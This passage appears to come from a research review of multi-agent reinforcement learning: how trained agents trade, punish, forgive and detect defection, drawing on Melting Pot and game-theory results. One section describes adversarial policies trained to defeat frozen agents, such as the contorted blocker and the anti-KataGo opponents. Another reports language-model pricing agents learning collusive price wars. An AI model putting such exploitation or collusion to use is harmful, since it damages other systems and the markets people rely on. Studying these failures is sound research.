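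An agent has trouble gathering both kinds of food alone. Daylight lasts 24 steps, about long enough to empty one patch, and the night lasts another 24. An agent in the dark loses up to 10 per step, and the only fully safe place is a 3 × 3 area around a campfire. So the agents spend most of the night close together, usually with one kind of food each and nothing to do.

The game has no trading action. Agents can only move, wait, pick up the food on their cell or put down half a unit. For about 55,000 training iterations they sat out the night, and then they discovered an exchange that Garbus and Pollack call drop-swap. Two agents on neighbouring cells each put down half a unit, then change places and pick up each other's food. In four of the first five runs, the four agents settled into two regular pairs and together traded about nine units of each food over three nights. The long nights by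 the fire seem to have been essential. When Garbus and Pollack removed the penalty for darkness, agents sometimes dropped food they couldn't use, but hardly any gave something back.

The agents kept their distance, although meeting on a single cell would have been simpler. Garbus and Pollack suspected that they did this so that each had time to take its food back before a cheating partner could reach it.

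### Cheating partners and thieving outsiders

To test this, they replaced one agent's moves with their own while the other policies ran as usual. They tried two ways of cheating. In one, the agent put food down, waited for its partner to do the same, then picked its own food up again and went for the partner's. In the other, it tried to grab the partner's food without offering any. They made every agent in four runs cheat in both ways, and every partner withdrew its offer, walking back to its old cell if necessary.

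This surprised them, because half a unit of food isn't worth much to its owner. An owner that loses it runs out five steps sooner and receives 0.5 less reward, while a completed exchange brings more than 4.

They then sent each agent to steal from the other pair, and the thieves took food from seven of the eight pairs at least once. Some pairs ignored the thief completely. Others would not start trading while an outsider was next to them, and some stopped trading after the first theft. A pair might guard its food against one outsider and ignore another.

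The tests with cheating partners are a positive control for the tests with thieves. They show that the agents can take food back when a partner cheats in an exchange, and that they will do so for as little as half a unit. A reader who saw only the tests with thieves would naturally conclude that the agents had no defence.

However, the two situations differ in more than who is cheating. An agent could pass every partner test with the rule "take your food back unless there is food on your partner's cell", which doesn't require it to recognise cheating. That rule doesn't protect against an outsider who steals when both offers are on the ground. An outsider may also be closer to the food than its owner, who then can't save it. And a single successful theft counted against a pair, however many attempts had failed.

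The foragers may also be able to retaliate but choose not to. An agent loses nothing by taking food back from a partner who cheats, because the exchange has already failed. But if it refuses to trade near an outsider, it gives up exchanges that might have worked. Suppose an agent gains 4 from a successful exchange and loses 0.5 when a thief takes its food. If its only alternative is not trading, it should keep trying until thieves spoil almost nine attempts in ten.

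If the pairs were not holding back, they may have failed to notice the theft. An agent at the fire could see the whole 3 × 3 area, so it had the information it needed to spot a thief. But its network may have learned to use only information about the partner and the food during an exchange.

This is more likely because the network receives information about each of the other agents through a separate set of inputs, or identity channels, so what it learns about its partner may not carry over to anyone else. That would explain why a pair could resist one outsider and ignore another. When Garbus and Pollack kept the usual partners away from the fire, many of the new pairings exchanged nothing, although some traded almost as much as possible. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* reports a related effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents that were told at the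 start of a match which opponent they faced no longer had to work out how it behaved, and ended up defecting on each other.

An experimenter could test this by showing the thief to its victims through the channels that normally show each victim its partner. If the pairs then protected their food, they probably had the right response but had not connected it to outsiders.

Training history could also explain the thefts. A partner can cheat in every exchange, but an outsider with its own partner usually has a better option than stealing, so agents may get less practice against theft. Garbus and Pollack speculate that a pair that learned to trade long before the other pair would have met more thieves and learned to defend itself better, but they did not test this. In the claiming game, Savcı found that teams trained alongside defectors learned to resist them.

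### Food left for a disrupter

In the fifth run the agents divided up the patches differently. The purple agent gathered both foods itself and had little reason to trade. Blue and orange shared a fruit patch, while pink had a whole patch of greens, so both had reason to trade with pink. Pink first dropped some greens a little way from blue. Orange went to collect them, and pink and blue traded while orange was gone. Pink did this every time Garbus and Pollack tested the final version of the agents.

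They then took control of pink and withheld the gift. Orange responded by standing on a cell that pink and blue needed for the exchange. When blue put down a fruit, orange moved onto that cell, where it could take the fruit before pink did.

Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, an idea that researchers use to explain food sharing in animals and people. Those with plenty let others take some of their food because they would lose more by defending it. The numbers fit this explanation, since pink has more greens than it can match with fruit. Half a unit of greens is worth about 0.5 to pink but more than 4 to orange, which has fruit to eat with it. Pink gains by giving it away if that saves more than about one exchange in eight.

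That makes forbearance plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Similar behaviour appeared in three of ten further runs with unequal supplies of the two foods, so the gifts were not a fluke. But Garbus and Pollack report the test without a gift for only one run. Pink never tried to trade with blue until it had left food for orange, so the human had to steer pink through the exchange as well as withhold the gift. Orange may have been reacting to pink's unfamiliar movements. A better comparison would have the human steer pink in the same way but still leave the food.

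The test suggests that the gift prevents orange from interfering, but it doesn't show that pink gives food only when orange would otherwise interfere. Pink might go through the same routine with orange shut out of the camp, which would be easy to check.

A bigger problem is that forbearance requires an ability to retaliate, and the game has no punishment action. Pink could perhaps block orange's path or snatch the greens back, but nobody has shown that it can do either effectively. Pink might tolerate the theft to placate an agent it cannot punish. Orange comes closest to punishing anyone, and Garbus and Pollack describe its interference as an indirect form of punishment. But orange also stands to gain a fruit by interfering, so ordinary theft explains its behaviour just as well.

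### When costly punishment pays

If an agent can pay to punish, it is possible to calculate whether it should. Let c be the cost of punishing once, and q the chance that this makes the target reform, meaning that it cooperates from then on when it would otherwise have kept defecting. Reform brings the punisher an extra g in every later round. The discount factor d says how much a reward counts if it comes one round later, so the gains from reform are worth gd + gd² + gd³ and so on, which adds up to g·d/(1 − d). A selfish agent should therefore punish if

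q·g·d/(1 − d) > c

With c = 1 and g = 2, a patient agent (d = 0.9) values the gains from reform at 18, so it should punish whenever q is above 1/18, or about 0.06. It should therefore punish even if it expects to fail nine times out of ten. An impatient agent (d = 0.5) values the gains at only 2, so it should punish only if q is above 0.5, meaning that punishment works more often than not.

The value of q should include only reform that punishment *causes*. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could also punish each other. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and adding punishment didn't make this any more likely. Under some conditions, punishment made the partner more likely to defect and to punish in return. In such a game,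 q is close to zero even though many defectors reform, and retaliation adds to c.

A scripted defector always defects, so q is zero. A punisher therefore can't make up for what it loses by punishing through the defector's reform, however small the loss or however patient the punisher.

An agent that has just met a defector can't know whether the defector will ever reform, though. Suppose half of all defectors can be reformed, and each punishment has a 0.4 chance of reforming one of these. Then q starts at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is above the patient agent's threshold. Each failure makes it more likely that this defector can't be reformed, so q drops to 0.15, then 0.11, then 0.07, and after a fourth failure to 0.05, which is below the threshold. The agent should therefore punish four times and then stop. An agent with no disposition to punish would never start, so the rounds just after the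 first defection are the most informative about disposition.

Tang and colleagues' adaptive punisher uses a cruder version of this logic, with one exception. If defection is already rare, the agent doesn't treat the lack of further improvement as a failure, because punishment may be keeping it rare.

### Defectors that respond to punishment

Whether punishment evolves can depend on whether defectors respond to it. In *When Punishment Pays*, Roberts (2013) simulated evolution in groups of three, in which contributions to a common pool were doubled and shared equally. Punishers gave up 1 unit of payoff to take 3 from their target. When defectors ignored punishment, only about 1% of the population were cooperators and 0.1% were punishers. Roberts then introduced responsive defectors, which cooperate as long as they have lost more from punishment than from cooperating. Cooperators rose to 94%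 of the population and punishers to 51%.

Contributing 1 returns 2/3 to each member, so the contributor loses 1/3. A defector that has lost 3 to punishment will make nine contributions before it has lost as much by contributing. Each contribution gives the punisher 2/3, so a punisher that gives up 1 to punish receives 6 in return.

Only about half the population punished, because one punisher in a group is often enough and the others do better by leaving it to that player. So a cooperator that doesn't punish in a group experiment may be relying on others to do it. Testing it as the only possible punisher would rule out that explanation.

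*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a collection of test scenarios for trained agents, includes both kinds of defector in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One partner typically defects whatever happens. Another defects until the agent defects against it, then plays tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last move. Retaliating only limits the agent's losses against the first partner, but it can lead to lasting cooperation with the second, worth about 3 per round.

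Retaliating in this game means withdrawing cooperation, which raises the agent's payoff against both partners, so these scenarios don't test for forbearance. Adding a punishment that lowers the agent's own payoff would let them test for it. A forbearing agent should stop punishing the stubborn partner but keep punishing the responsive one until it reforms. A language model's output may also include the claim that punishing isn't worth the loss, but a change in its behaviour when q changes would be better evidence.

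A self-interested defector has reason to stop only if it loses more from punishment than it gained by defecting. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) checks this for trading algorithms by comparing three versions of the same game from the same starting state. In the first, nobody defects; in the second, one player defects and the other ignores it; in the third, the other player responds as it has learned to. The loss from that response cancelled out the gain from defecting. During training, defections became more common until around episode 18,000 and then declined, and apparent punishments followed the same pattern. Someone who looked only at late training would therefore see little punishment, possibly because earlier punishment had deterred defection.

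However, agents don't always learn to punish when punishing would benefit them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices against a scripted rival that undercut them. A price war would have deterred the rival and been worth its cost. The models learned to match the rival's price cuts, but none learned to wage a price war, which they rarely tried. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the models learned to wage them, but in three of four runs only in situations like those where the wars had been forced. Forbearance can't explain why the models didn't learn price wars on their own, because punishing was the better choice.

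Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, found that their agents learned to punish only when it immediately increased their own reward. In populations of five, punishing a defector either lowered the punisher's net reward by 3 or raised it by 2, depending on the reward scheme. No population learned to punish when doing so lowered the reward by 3, and every population learned to cooperate when punishing raised it by 2. With their discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 3 is worthwhile under the formula if q·g is above 1/3, which seems a low threshold. But these defectors changed their behaviour through gradual training, so a single punishment probably had very little effect. The agents' failure to punish may therefore have been reasonable, at least from a selfish point of view.

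### Mistakes and forgiveness

Cooperators sometimes defect by accident, which gives an agent another reason not to retaliate immediately. Suppose that 5% of players always defect, and that the others cooperate but defect by mistake 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 players, 500 are defectors, and 475 of the 9,500 cooperators will defect by mistake in a given round. A player that has defected once is therefore a real defector with probability 500/975, or 0.51. About 24 cooperators will defect by mistake twice in a row, so after two defections the probability is 500/524, or 0.95.

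Punishing a cooperator that defected by mistake can't reform it, because it was going to cooperate anyway. If punishment reforms a real defector with probability 0.1, q is about 0.05 after one defection and 0.095 after two. The patient agent's threshold was 0.056, so that agent should ignore the first defection and punish the second.

Punishing the wrong players can also delay cooperation. When Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents could punish only their own partners, much of the early punishment fell on cooperators. The agents did not learn to cooperate in large numbers until around episode 350, and the researchers think this early punishment discouraged them.

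Withdrawing cooperation has a similar problem. After a single slip, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, just as two sellers with the forgiving hand-written rule would take turns cutting prices. Generous tit-for-tat, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1992, avoids this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. How often it can do this without making defection profitable depends on the payoffs. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here, an opponent that defects once and then cooperates gains 2 in the first round, by getting 5 instead of 3, and loses 3 in the next round if the generous player retaliates. If the generous player forgives with probability f, the expected loss is 3(1 − f), which is at least 2 only if f is at most 1/3.

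Language models can produce a similar pattern of retaliation and forgiveness. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a game in which two players each choose a quantity to produce. When the researchers raised one player's quantity to 5.625, the other player, a language model, chose 5.0. About 4.69 would have maximised its profit, so it gave up a little profit to produce more, although it may just have picked a round number. When the researchers cut the opponent's quantity to 2.5 in the next round, the model went back to 3.75.

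A single forced defection is a poor test because a forgiving agent may let it pass. Generous tit-for-tat would do so in a third of trials, and an agent that waits for a second defection would do so every time. After ten defections in a row, the chance that generous tit-for-tat had never retaliated would be about 1 in 59,000.

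## Agents with a separate detector for defection

The foragers that ignored a thief may never have registered the theft. This is hard to check in an agent with a single network, because no identifiable part of it has the job of recognising theft. Some researchers build agents in two parts instead, with a detector that estimates how cooperative the other players are and a separate rule that decides how to respond. An experimenter can then test the detector alone, or bypass it and give the rule the correct answer. (Language models have no such division, although researchers can sometimes read a model's belief about its opponent from its internal activity.)

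### Why defection is hard to see

Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is a single move that both players can see, but in a gridworld, a simulated environment made of square cells, it is usually a pattern spread over many moves. In Clean Up, a popular gridworld, five players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a river elsewhere on the map, and apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Players can clean the river, but they can't pick apples while doing it.

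A free-rider in this game picks apples, as everyone else does. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, point out that individual moves amount to cooperation or defection only in combination. Each player also sees only the area around itself, so a player at the river may not know what the others are doing in the orchard. The harm comes later, when apples fail to grow back.

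A detector therefore needs to draw on a period of play rather than a single moment. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) built one in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* for a game in which two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. They trained a cooperative policy and a selfish one, then trained a network to distinguish them using recorded sequences of 40 to 70 frames. When they tested the network on blends of the two policies, its estimate of cooperation rose almost linearly with the cooperative policy's share, and was based mainly on how often a player fired.

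This is good evidence that the detector worked, but only for opponents built from the same two policies. A defector with a different style might have evaded it. The detector also became less accurate when the opponent switched policies quickly, because the agent needed several episodes to detect each switch.

Slow detection also weakens deterrence. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) analyses players who run a statistical test for deviations and punish when the test is positive. If a deviation can go unnoticed for τ periods, whether cooperation holds depends on β^τ instead of β, where β is the discount factor. With β = 0.99 and τ = 50, β^τ is about 0.61, so even very patient players become much easier to tempt into defecting.

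### Agents told who cooperates

*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of agents, those that have to detect cooperation and those that are told about it. Four agents each collect coins in their own room. A coin gives a reward of 2 to the agent of its colour, whoever collects it, but an agent that collects another agent's coin loses 1. In one version, the agents form two pairs that can help each other. In the other, they form a circle, where A can help only B, B only C, C only D, and D only A.

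Ordinary tit-for-tat fails in the circle because no agent can repay the one that helped it. Graph-based tit-for-tat keeps a table of how much each agent cooperates with each of the others. It looks for loops through which help returns to the agent that gave it, and adjusts how much help it gives accordingly.

To fill in the table, an agent first trains policies in self-play, including a selfish one for each player and others that also count a particular partner's reward. It then compares each move a player makes with these policies:

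cooperation of A with B = [Q_help(s, a) − Q_self(s, a)] / [V_help(s) − V_self(s)]

Here Q_help(s, a) is the expected return from A's move a in situation s if B's reward counts as well as A's own, and Q_self(s, a) is the expected return if only A's counts. V_help and V_self are the corresponding values of the situation before A moves. The agent treats negative results as zero and averages over time, so one odd move doesn't change its estimate much.

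Le Gléau and colleagues measured safety, which is how much an agent earns against three defectors compared with what it would earn by defecting too. They also measured the incentive to cooperate, which is how much a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting when the other three use the agent's strategy. The figures are rewards per 100 steps, and those for unconditional cooperators come from a separate set of runs.

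| Agent | Safety, pairs | Safety, circle | Incentive, pairs | Incentive, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the level of cooperation | −0.4 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Has to detect it | −13.2 | −14.1 | −7.7 | −16.0 |
| Always cooperates | −15.2 | −15.2 | −17.8 | −17.8 |

The agents that had to detect cooperation lost about 90% as much to defectors as agents that never retaliate. Their partners also did better by defecting. Le Gléau and colleagues found that an agent without the correct information struggles to protect itself or encourage cooperation. Both versions use the same response rule, so a missing disposition can't explain the difference.

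A restricted view can't explain the failure either, since the agents could see the whole grid and every action. The problem was in turning what they saw into an estimate. The problem also barely showed when the agents played each other. Average total reward fell only from 62.8 to 59.9 in pairs and from 64.9 to 57.9 in the circle, so a researcher who never introduced a defector could easily have missed it.

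The comparison rests on only three runs of 500 steps per condition, although the differences in safety are large compared with the variation between runs. The informed agents also received a map of who was *able* to help whom, which the others had to work out. Some of the loss may come from errors the others made in working out the map. Giving the map to both groups would settle this.

### The action that harms me most

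Tang and colleagues' adaptive punisher, which gradually gives up on defectors that don't respond, has a different kind of detector. A network looks at the punisher's observation and the actions of everyone except one target player. It then assigns a probability to each action the target could take. Training pushes the network to favour actions that reduce the punisher's immediate reward, with a bonus for spreading the probability out. If training succeeds completely, the probability of action a is

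σ(a) = exp(−r(a)/β) / Σ exp(−r(a′)/β)

where r(a) is the punisher's reward if the target takes action a, β is now the weight on the bonus, and the sum covers all the target's possible actions.

An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of possible actions. In the five-player pool game, holding back reduces the punisher's earnings, so it always gets a probability above one half and counts as a defection.

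The size of the fine then depends on how harmful the action was compared with the worst available action. When Tang and colleagues allowed partial contributions, a player that gave nothing got the full fine, one that gave 0.1 got 79% of it, and one that gave 0.2 got 70%.

Tang and colleagues say the punishment is harsher when defections are more frequent, which is only partly true of their formulas. Each extra defection can bring another fine, so the total fined may grow. But the size of each fine depends on the harm done, and the chance of a fine falls if defections don't become rarer.

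They also tested each part by replacing it. With a random network in place of the detector, the agents' total reward fell from 24.6 to 0.01 in the Coin Game and from 439 to 61 in a foraging game. When they kept the detector but fixed the probability of punishing at 1, the totals hardly changed. The agents had learned to avoid punishment, so the punisher's persistence rarely mattered.

The detector is essential for learning to cooperate in these games. However, a random network both misses defections and fines players for cooperating, and those fines could explain much of the failure to learn cooperation. Testing a detector that never reported anything would show the effect of missed defections without false accusations.

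"The action that harms me most" is a doubtful definition of defection, because whether an action counts depends on what else was possible. Suppose a neighbour can take zero, one or five of an agent's apples, each worth 1, and β is 1. Taking five gets a probability of 0.98 and taking one gets only 0.02, well below the threshold of one third. The small theft doesn't count as defection because a larger one was possible. If the neighbour can instead give one, two or three apples, giving one counts as defection.

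The definition also covers only harm to the agent itself, so an agent wouldn't notice a player who steals only from others. And because the detector learns from immediate rewards, it should work poorly in a game like Clean Up, where neglecting the river doesn't reduce anyone's reward at first. The foraging result is some evidence against this. Picking a forbidden berry in that game permanently reduces the value of ordinary berries from 3 to 1, and the detector still worked, perhaps because the loss begins with the next berry.

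Lerer and Peysakhovich (2022), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, instead detect defection by what the defector gains. Their method dates from 2017, and Le Gléau and colleagues built on it. The agent simulates the rest of the game twice, once from its partner's actual move and once from the move a cooperator would have made. The difference in the partner's reward is the partner's gain from deviating. Once the total gain exceeds a fixed threshold, the agent defects for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.

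The cooperative policy maximises the players' combined reward, so in a two-player game a partner can gain by deviating only if the agent loses at least as much. Under this definition, a clumsy move that hurts both players doesn't count as a defection, though it might under Tang and colleagues' rule. The method also allows for harmless differences in style. In the Coin Game, two of these agents averaged 63 points each, close to the 68 that unconditional cooperators averaged. Agents that treated *any* unexpected move as a defection, and then defected forever, averaged 2.

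### Detection without attribution

An agent can also detect defection from its own rewards alone, which is useful when its partner's actions are hidden. Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed a strategy that does this, called consequentialist conditional cooperation, in 2017. Training gives the agent estimates of what it should earn if its partner cooperates and what it would earn by cooperating with a defector. The agent sets a threshold between the two, cooperates while its average reward is above the threshold, and defects when the average is below it. If there is only one partner and bad luck is unlikely, a low reward also suggests who defected.

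In a larger group, an agent can't identify the defector from a drop in its own payoff. Suppose five harvesters share an orchard, and each gets 10 apples a day if they all pick carefully. A harvester that strips the trees gets 5 extra apples but reduces everyone's harvest by 2, including its own. If one does this, it gets 13 apples and the others get 8 each. A harvester that treats any harvest below 9 as a sign of defection will detect that something is wrong, but any of the other four could have caused the same drop.

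A harvest of 8 may be the result of bad weather rather than defection. Suppose one of a harvester's four neighbours strips the trees on 20% of days, and bad weather causes the same loss on another 10%. After a harvest of 8, the probability that someone defected is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If each neighbour is equally likely to be the defector, the probability for any one of them is only 0.67/4, or about 0.17. The harvester can therefore be fairly confident that it has been cheated, but if it fines a neighbour at random it will be wrong five times out of six, which may be too often for punishment to be worthwhile.

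The harvester can still withdraw cooperation by stripping the trees itself. Its own harvest rises from 8 to 11 and the defector's falls from 13 to 11, but the three innocent harvesters drop from 8 to 6. If they react the same way, all five end up with 5. Bad weather would start the same collapse, so an experimenter who compared defection with an equal loss from bad weather would find a retaliation contrast of zero, even though the harvester reliably responds to defection.

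In *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017) study groups that cooperate until one player deviates, then unite against that player. To do this, the others must have common knowledge of who deviated: they all know it, know that the others know it, and so on. When players can't observe the full state of the game, no general algorithm can decide whether a strategy for finding the deviator exists. An agent can therefore sometimes fail to identify a defector because of the game's structure rather than a limitation of its own.

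### What a supplied defector label proves

If an agent resumes retaliating once defectors are labeled, it already had a way to retaliate, and most likely it had failed to detect the defection or to identify who defected. The experimenter can distinguish these failures by first reporting only that *someone* defected and then naming the player. An agent that withdraws cooperation after the first report but fines nobody until the second probably couldn't tell who had defected.

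But forbearance can produce the same result. A harvester that is only 17% sure of its suspect may sensibly decide not to fine anyone, then change its mind when the label makes it certain. In that case, the label restores retaliation by making punishment worthwhile. The experimenter can test for this by making the fine cheaper without adding a label.

The agent also has to be able to read the label. Adding a new input to a frozen network won't work, because the network was never trained to use it. Retraining the agent with the input may itself teach it to retaliate. An input that the agent already relies on is better, and agents with a separate detector often have one. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained agents with a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish a player. The policy takes this prediction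 as an input, so an experimenter could overwrite it and leave everything else unchanged.

In their games, agents also take on the colour of the work they did most recently and turn grey when they eat, so grey agents are usually free-riders. An experimenter could turn a hard-working agent grey. If the others then punished it, they would be responding to the colour, not to free-riding. That would show that they can punish a marked agent, but it would be weaker evidence that they are disposed to punish defection.

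When Vinitsky and colleagues let their detector keep learning throughout training, the group's total reward rose early and then fell quickly. They suggest that the detector may have forgotten how to recognise free-riding once it became rare, although they couldn't rule out other causes. They solved the problem by freezing the detector partway through training. A cooperator trained for a long time among other cooperators might lose its ability to detect defection in the same way, and labelling defection for it would then restore retaliation.

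A defection label should change an agent's information without changing its incentives, which is hard to achieve. Hughes and colleagues compared Clean Up groups in which players could identify each other and see everyone's recent contributions with groups in which they couldn't. Both people and trained agents contributed more when they were identifiable. But the agents' reward included a penalty for contributing less than the group average, which was calculated from the displayed contributions. Hiding the contributions therefore changed the agents' incentives as well as their information. The people may also have contributed more because others could see what they did.

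Labelling errors can also hide retaliation. Suppose an agent retaliates after 60% of defections and 10% of harmless moves, a contrast of 0.5. If the experimenter mislabels a fifth of the events in each group, the measured rates are 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5 and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, and the contrast falls to 0.3. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, prove a worst-case version. They measure punishment as the difference between an agent's behaviour after defection and after cooperation, and show that errors reduce the guaranteed difference by twice the error rate. At an error rate of a fifth, a guaranteed difference of 0.5 would fall to 0.1.

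If the agent still doesn't retaliate when given a correct label, the result is much harder to interpret. The agent may have no disposition to retaliate, it may be holding back because punishing would reduce its own reward too much, or it may be unable to act on the label, for example because the defector is out of range. Before drawing any conclusion, the experimenter should check that the agent responds to the label in a familiar situation. Even an agent that passes this check may fail to use the label when the defector's behaviour is unlike anything in its training.

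## Agents confused by unfamiliar opponents

Unfamiliar behaviour can disrupt a trained agent's whole policy, and the clearest evidence of this comes from contests, where tolerance can't explain a loss.

### A blocker that wins by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied simulated robots that other researchers had trained for at least 680 million time steps to compete one-on-one. The robots had practised against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, which should have made them hard to surprise. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Each robot observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

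Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's own training. The original blocker had stopped the runner in 47% of games. The new one stopped the runner in 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground and lay contorted, and the runner fell over without touching it.

The game is zero-sum, so a runner gains nothing by letting the blocker win, and there is no defection for it to overlook. Restraint therefore can't explain its defeats. Either the new blocker was good at blocking, or something about it disrupted the runner's policy.

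To find out which, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, replacing that part of its input with a fixed, typical starting position. They left everything else unchanged.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 78% |
| New | 86% | 1% at most |

Blinding the runner made it worse against the original blocker, because it could no longer see what it had to avoid, but against the new blocker it won 99% of the time. So the runner was still able to run, and the body on the ground was not much of an obstacle. The runner had been falling because of how it reacted to seeing the blocker. Gleave and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner did better against the new blocker without seeing it, so it must have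 been misusing that information.

An experimenter could blind a cooperator in a similar way, by replacing its view of the defector with a recording of an ordinary partner. A cooperator that can't see the defector can't retaliate against it, so the experimenter has to measure something else, such as how efficiently the cooperator gathers food. If that improves, seeing the defector was probably disrupting it. If nothing changes, the cooperator was ignoring the defector, which fits an agent that isn't disposed to retaliate or one that fails to detect defection. An agent that stops gathering food to chase the defector would also gather more when blinded, but the experimenter would have seen the chase when the agent wasn't blinded.

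### Strange opponents that cause no trouble

Unfamiliar opponents don't always confuse an agent. Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all. These won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in a sumo game. They won 30% to 50% of games in a penalty shootout, but a kicker can presumably miss even when the goalkeeper does nothing. The researchers concluded that most of the robots coped with strange observations unless someone had optimised those observations against them.

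They also recorded the activity inside each victim's network and estimated how likely that activity would be against a normal opponent. Adversarial opponents produced the least likely activity, but random opponents produced activity only slightly more likely. Yet in You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial opponents won 86% of games and the random ones almost none. Unusual network activity is therefore weak evidence of confusion unless the agent also plays worse.

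The defector's origin also matters. A scripted defector is more like the random opponent, because nobody has searched for behaviour that confuses the agents it meets. An exploiter trained against its frozen victims, as the new blocker and Savcı's selfish agent were, could find behaviour that confuses them, and their confusion would then look like tolerance. Savcı's agent probably found no such behaviour, since it claimed the resource every time.

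Researchers can't rule out confusion just because a cooperator plays very well with its usual partners. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. When KataGo played without looking ahead, the first opponent got it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, a second opponent learned to lure KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. This opponent won 72% of games even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any human. Yet human amateurs could beat both opponents.

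### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, the collection of test scenarios mentioned earlier, uses games where cooperation is often possible. Researchers train a group of agents in a game, then test them without further learning alongside bots they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the collection with about 85 scenarios, and Agapiou and colleagues expanded it to more than 250 in 2022.

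In one of the games, eight players roam a map and pick up "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one player hits another with a beam, the two play a round of the prisoner's dilemma, and the mix of tokens each carries determines its move. Players can tell each other apart by colour but can't see what anyone is carrying, so a cautious player has to watch what a possible partner picks up. In one scenario, six trained agents meet two bots that mostly collect defect tokens. According to Leibo and colleagues, the six would do well to avoid these bots and cooperate with each other. In a companion scenario, the two bots mostly collect cooperate tokens.

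Leibo and colleagues trained selfish agents, which maximised their own reward, and prosocial agents, which maximised the group's average reward. They trained each type with three learning algorithms. The table shows the average reward per trained agent, as a range across the three algorithms.

| Co-players | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Training partners only | 7.1 to 7.3 | 18.6 to 22.8 |
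| Two unfamiliar cooperators | 10.7 to 10.8 | 11.9 to 13.8 |
| Two unfamiliar defectors | 7.0 to 7.4 | 6.2 to 6.6 |

The prosocial agents earned at least two-thirds less with the defectors than with their training partners. Exploitation may not explain all of this loss, because between 39% and 67% of it, depending on the algorithm, also appeared when the two strangers were cooperators. Confusion could explain that part, but so could other factors, such as the unfamiliar cooperators using up the cooperate tokens or starting fewer rounds.

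### What the score hides

Melting Pot converts these rewards to a score between 0 and 1:

score = (agent's reward − worst reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

The worst and best rewards are the lowest and highest earned by any agent tested in the scenario. The worst usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the best from an "exploiter", an agent trained on the test scenario itself to maximise its own reward. Against the two defectors, the random agent earned 0.5 and the exploiter 7.8. Prosocial agents trained with one of the algorithms earned 6.3, so their score was (6.3 − 0.5) / (7.8 − 0.5) = 0.79. That looks respectable for agents that had earned 20.0 with their training partners.

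Agents from the same group scored only 0.07 when one of them joined seven bots that always cooperated. The exploiter earned 55.7 there, presumably by defecting on everyone, and the prosocial agent earned 5.7. It therefore scored far lower in a scenario where nobody was trying to exploit it.

Even when the co-players do defect, a low score isn't enough to tell why the agent did badly. The prosocial agents may have recognised the defectors and cooperated with them anyway. They may never have learned to watch which tokens other players pick up, or the bots' unfamiliar movements may have disrupted their own collecting. Or they may have avoided the bots and lost more from missed rounds than they saved. Each of these would reduce their reward, which is all the score measures.

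A high score isn't evidence of retaliation either. The selfish agents scored up to 0.95 against the two defectors, but they earned about as much as they did with their training partners. Agents that defect on everyone would produce the same pattern, and their retaliation contrast would be zero.

Leibo and colleagues attribute similar drops in two other games to prosocial agents having learned only to cooperate, which let defectors exploit them. But their results suggest that exploitation doesn't fully explain the drops. One of the games is a stag hunt, in which two players do best if both choose "stag", but choosing stag is risky because it yields little if the other player chooses "hare". In one scenario, a single trained agent joined seven strangers that nearly always chose stag, so there was hardly anyone to exploit it. Prosocial agents still received less reward than with their training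 partners under all three algorithms. With one algorithm, their reward fell from 41.6 to 16.4, while the reward of selfish agents rose from 29.5 to 34.1.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a later contest based on Melting Pot. In the final round, 23 teams submitted agents for 51 unseen scenarios, and eight teams beat the best earlier result. The winning team used hand-written rules, including rules for telling its own agents from strangers. High-scoring teams often left the strangers badly off. In one recorded game, two submitted agents eliminated the only stranger and then shared the territory. Agents that attack every stranger could look like determined punishers in a test with a defector, even though they would also have attacked a harmless stranger.

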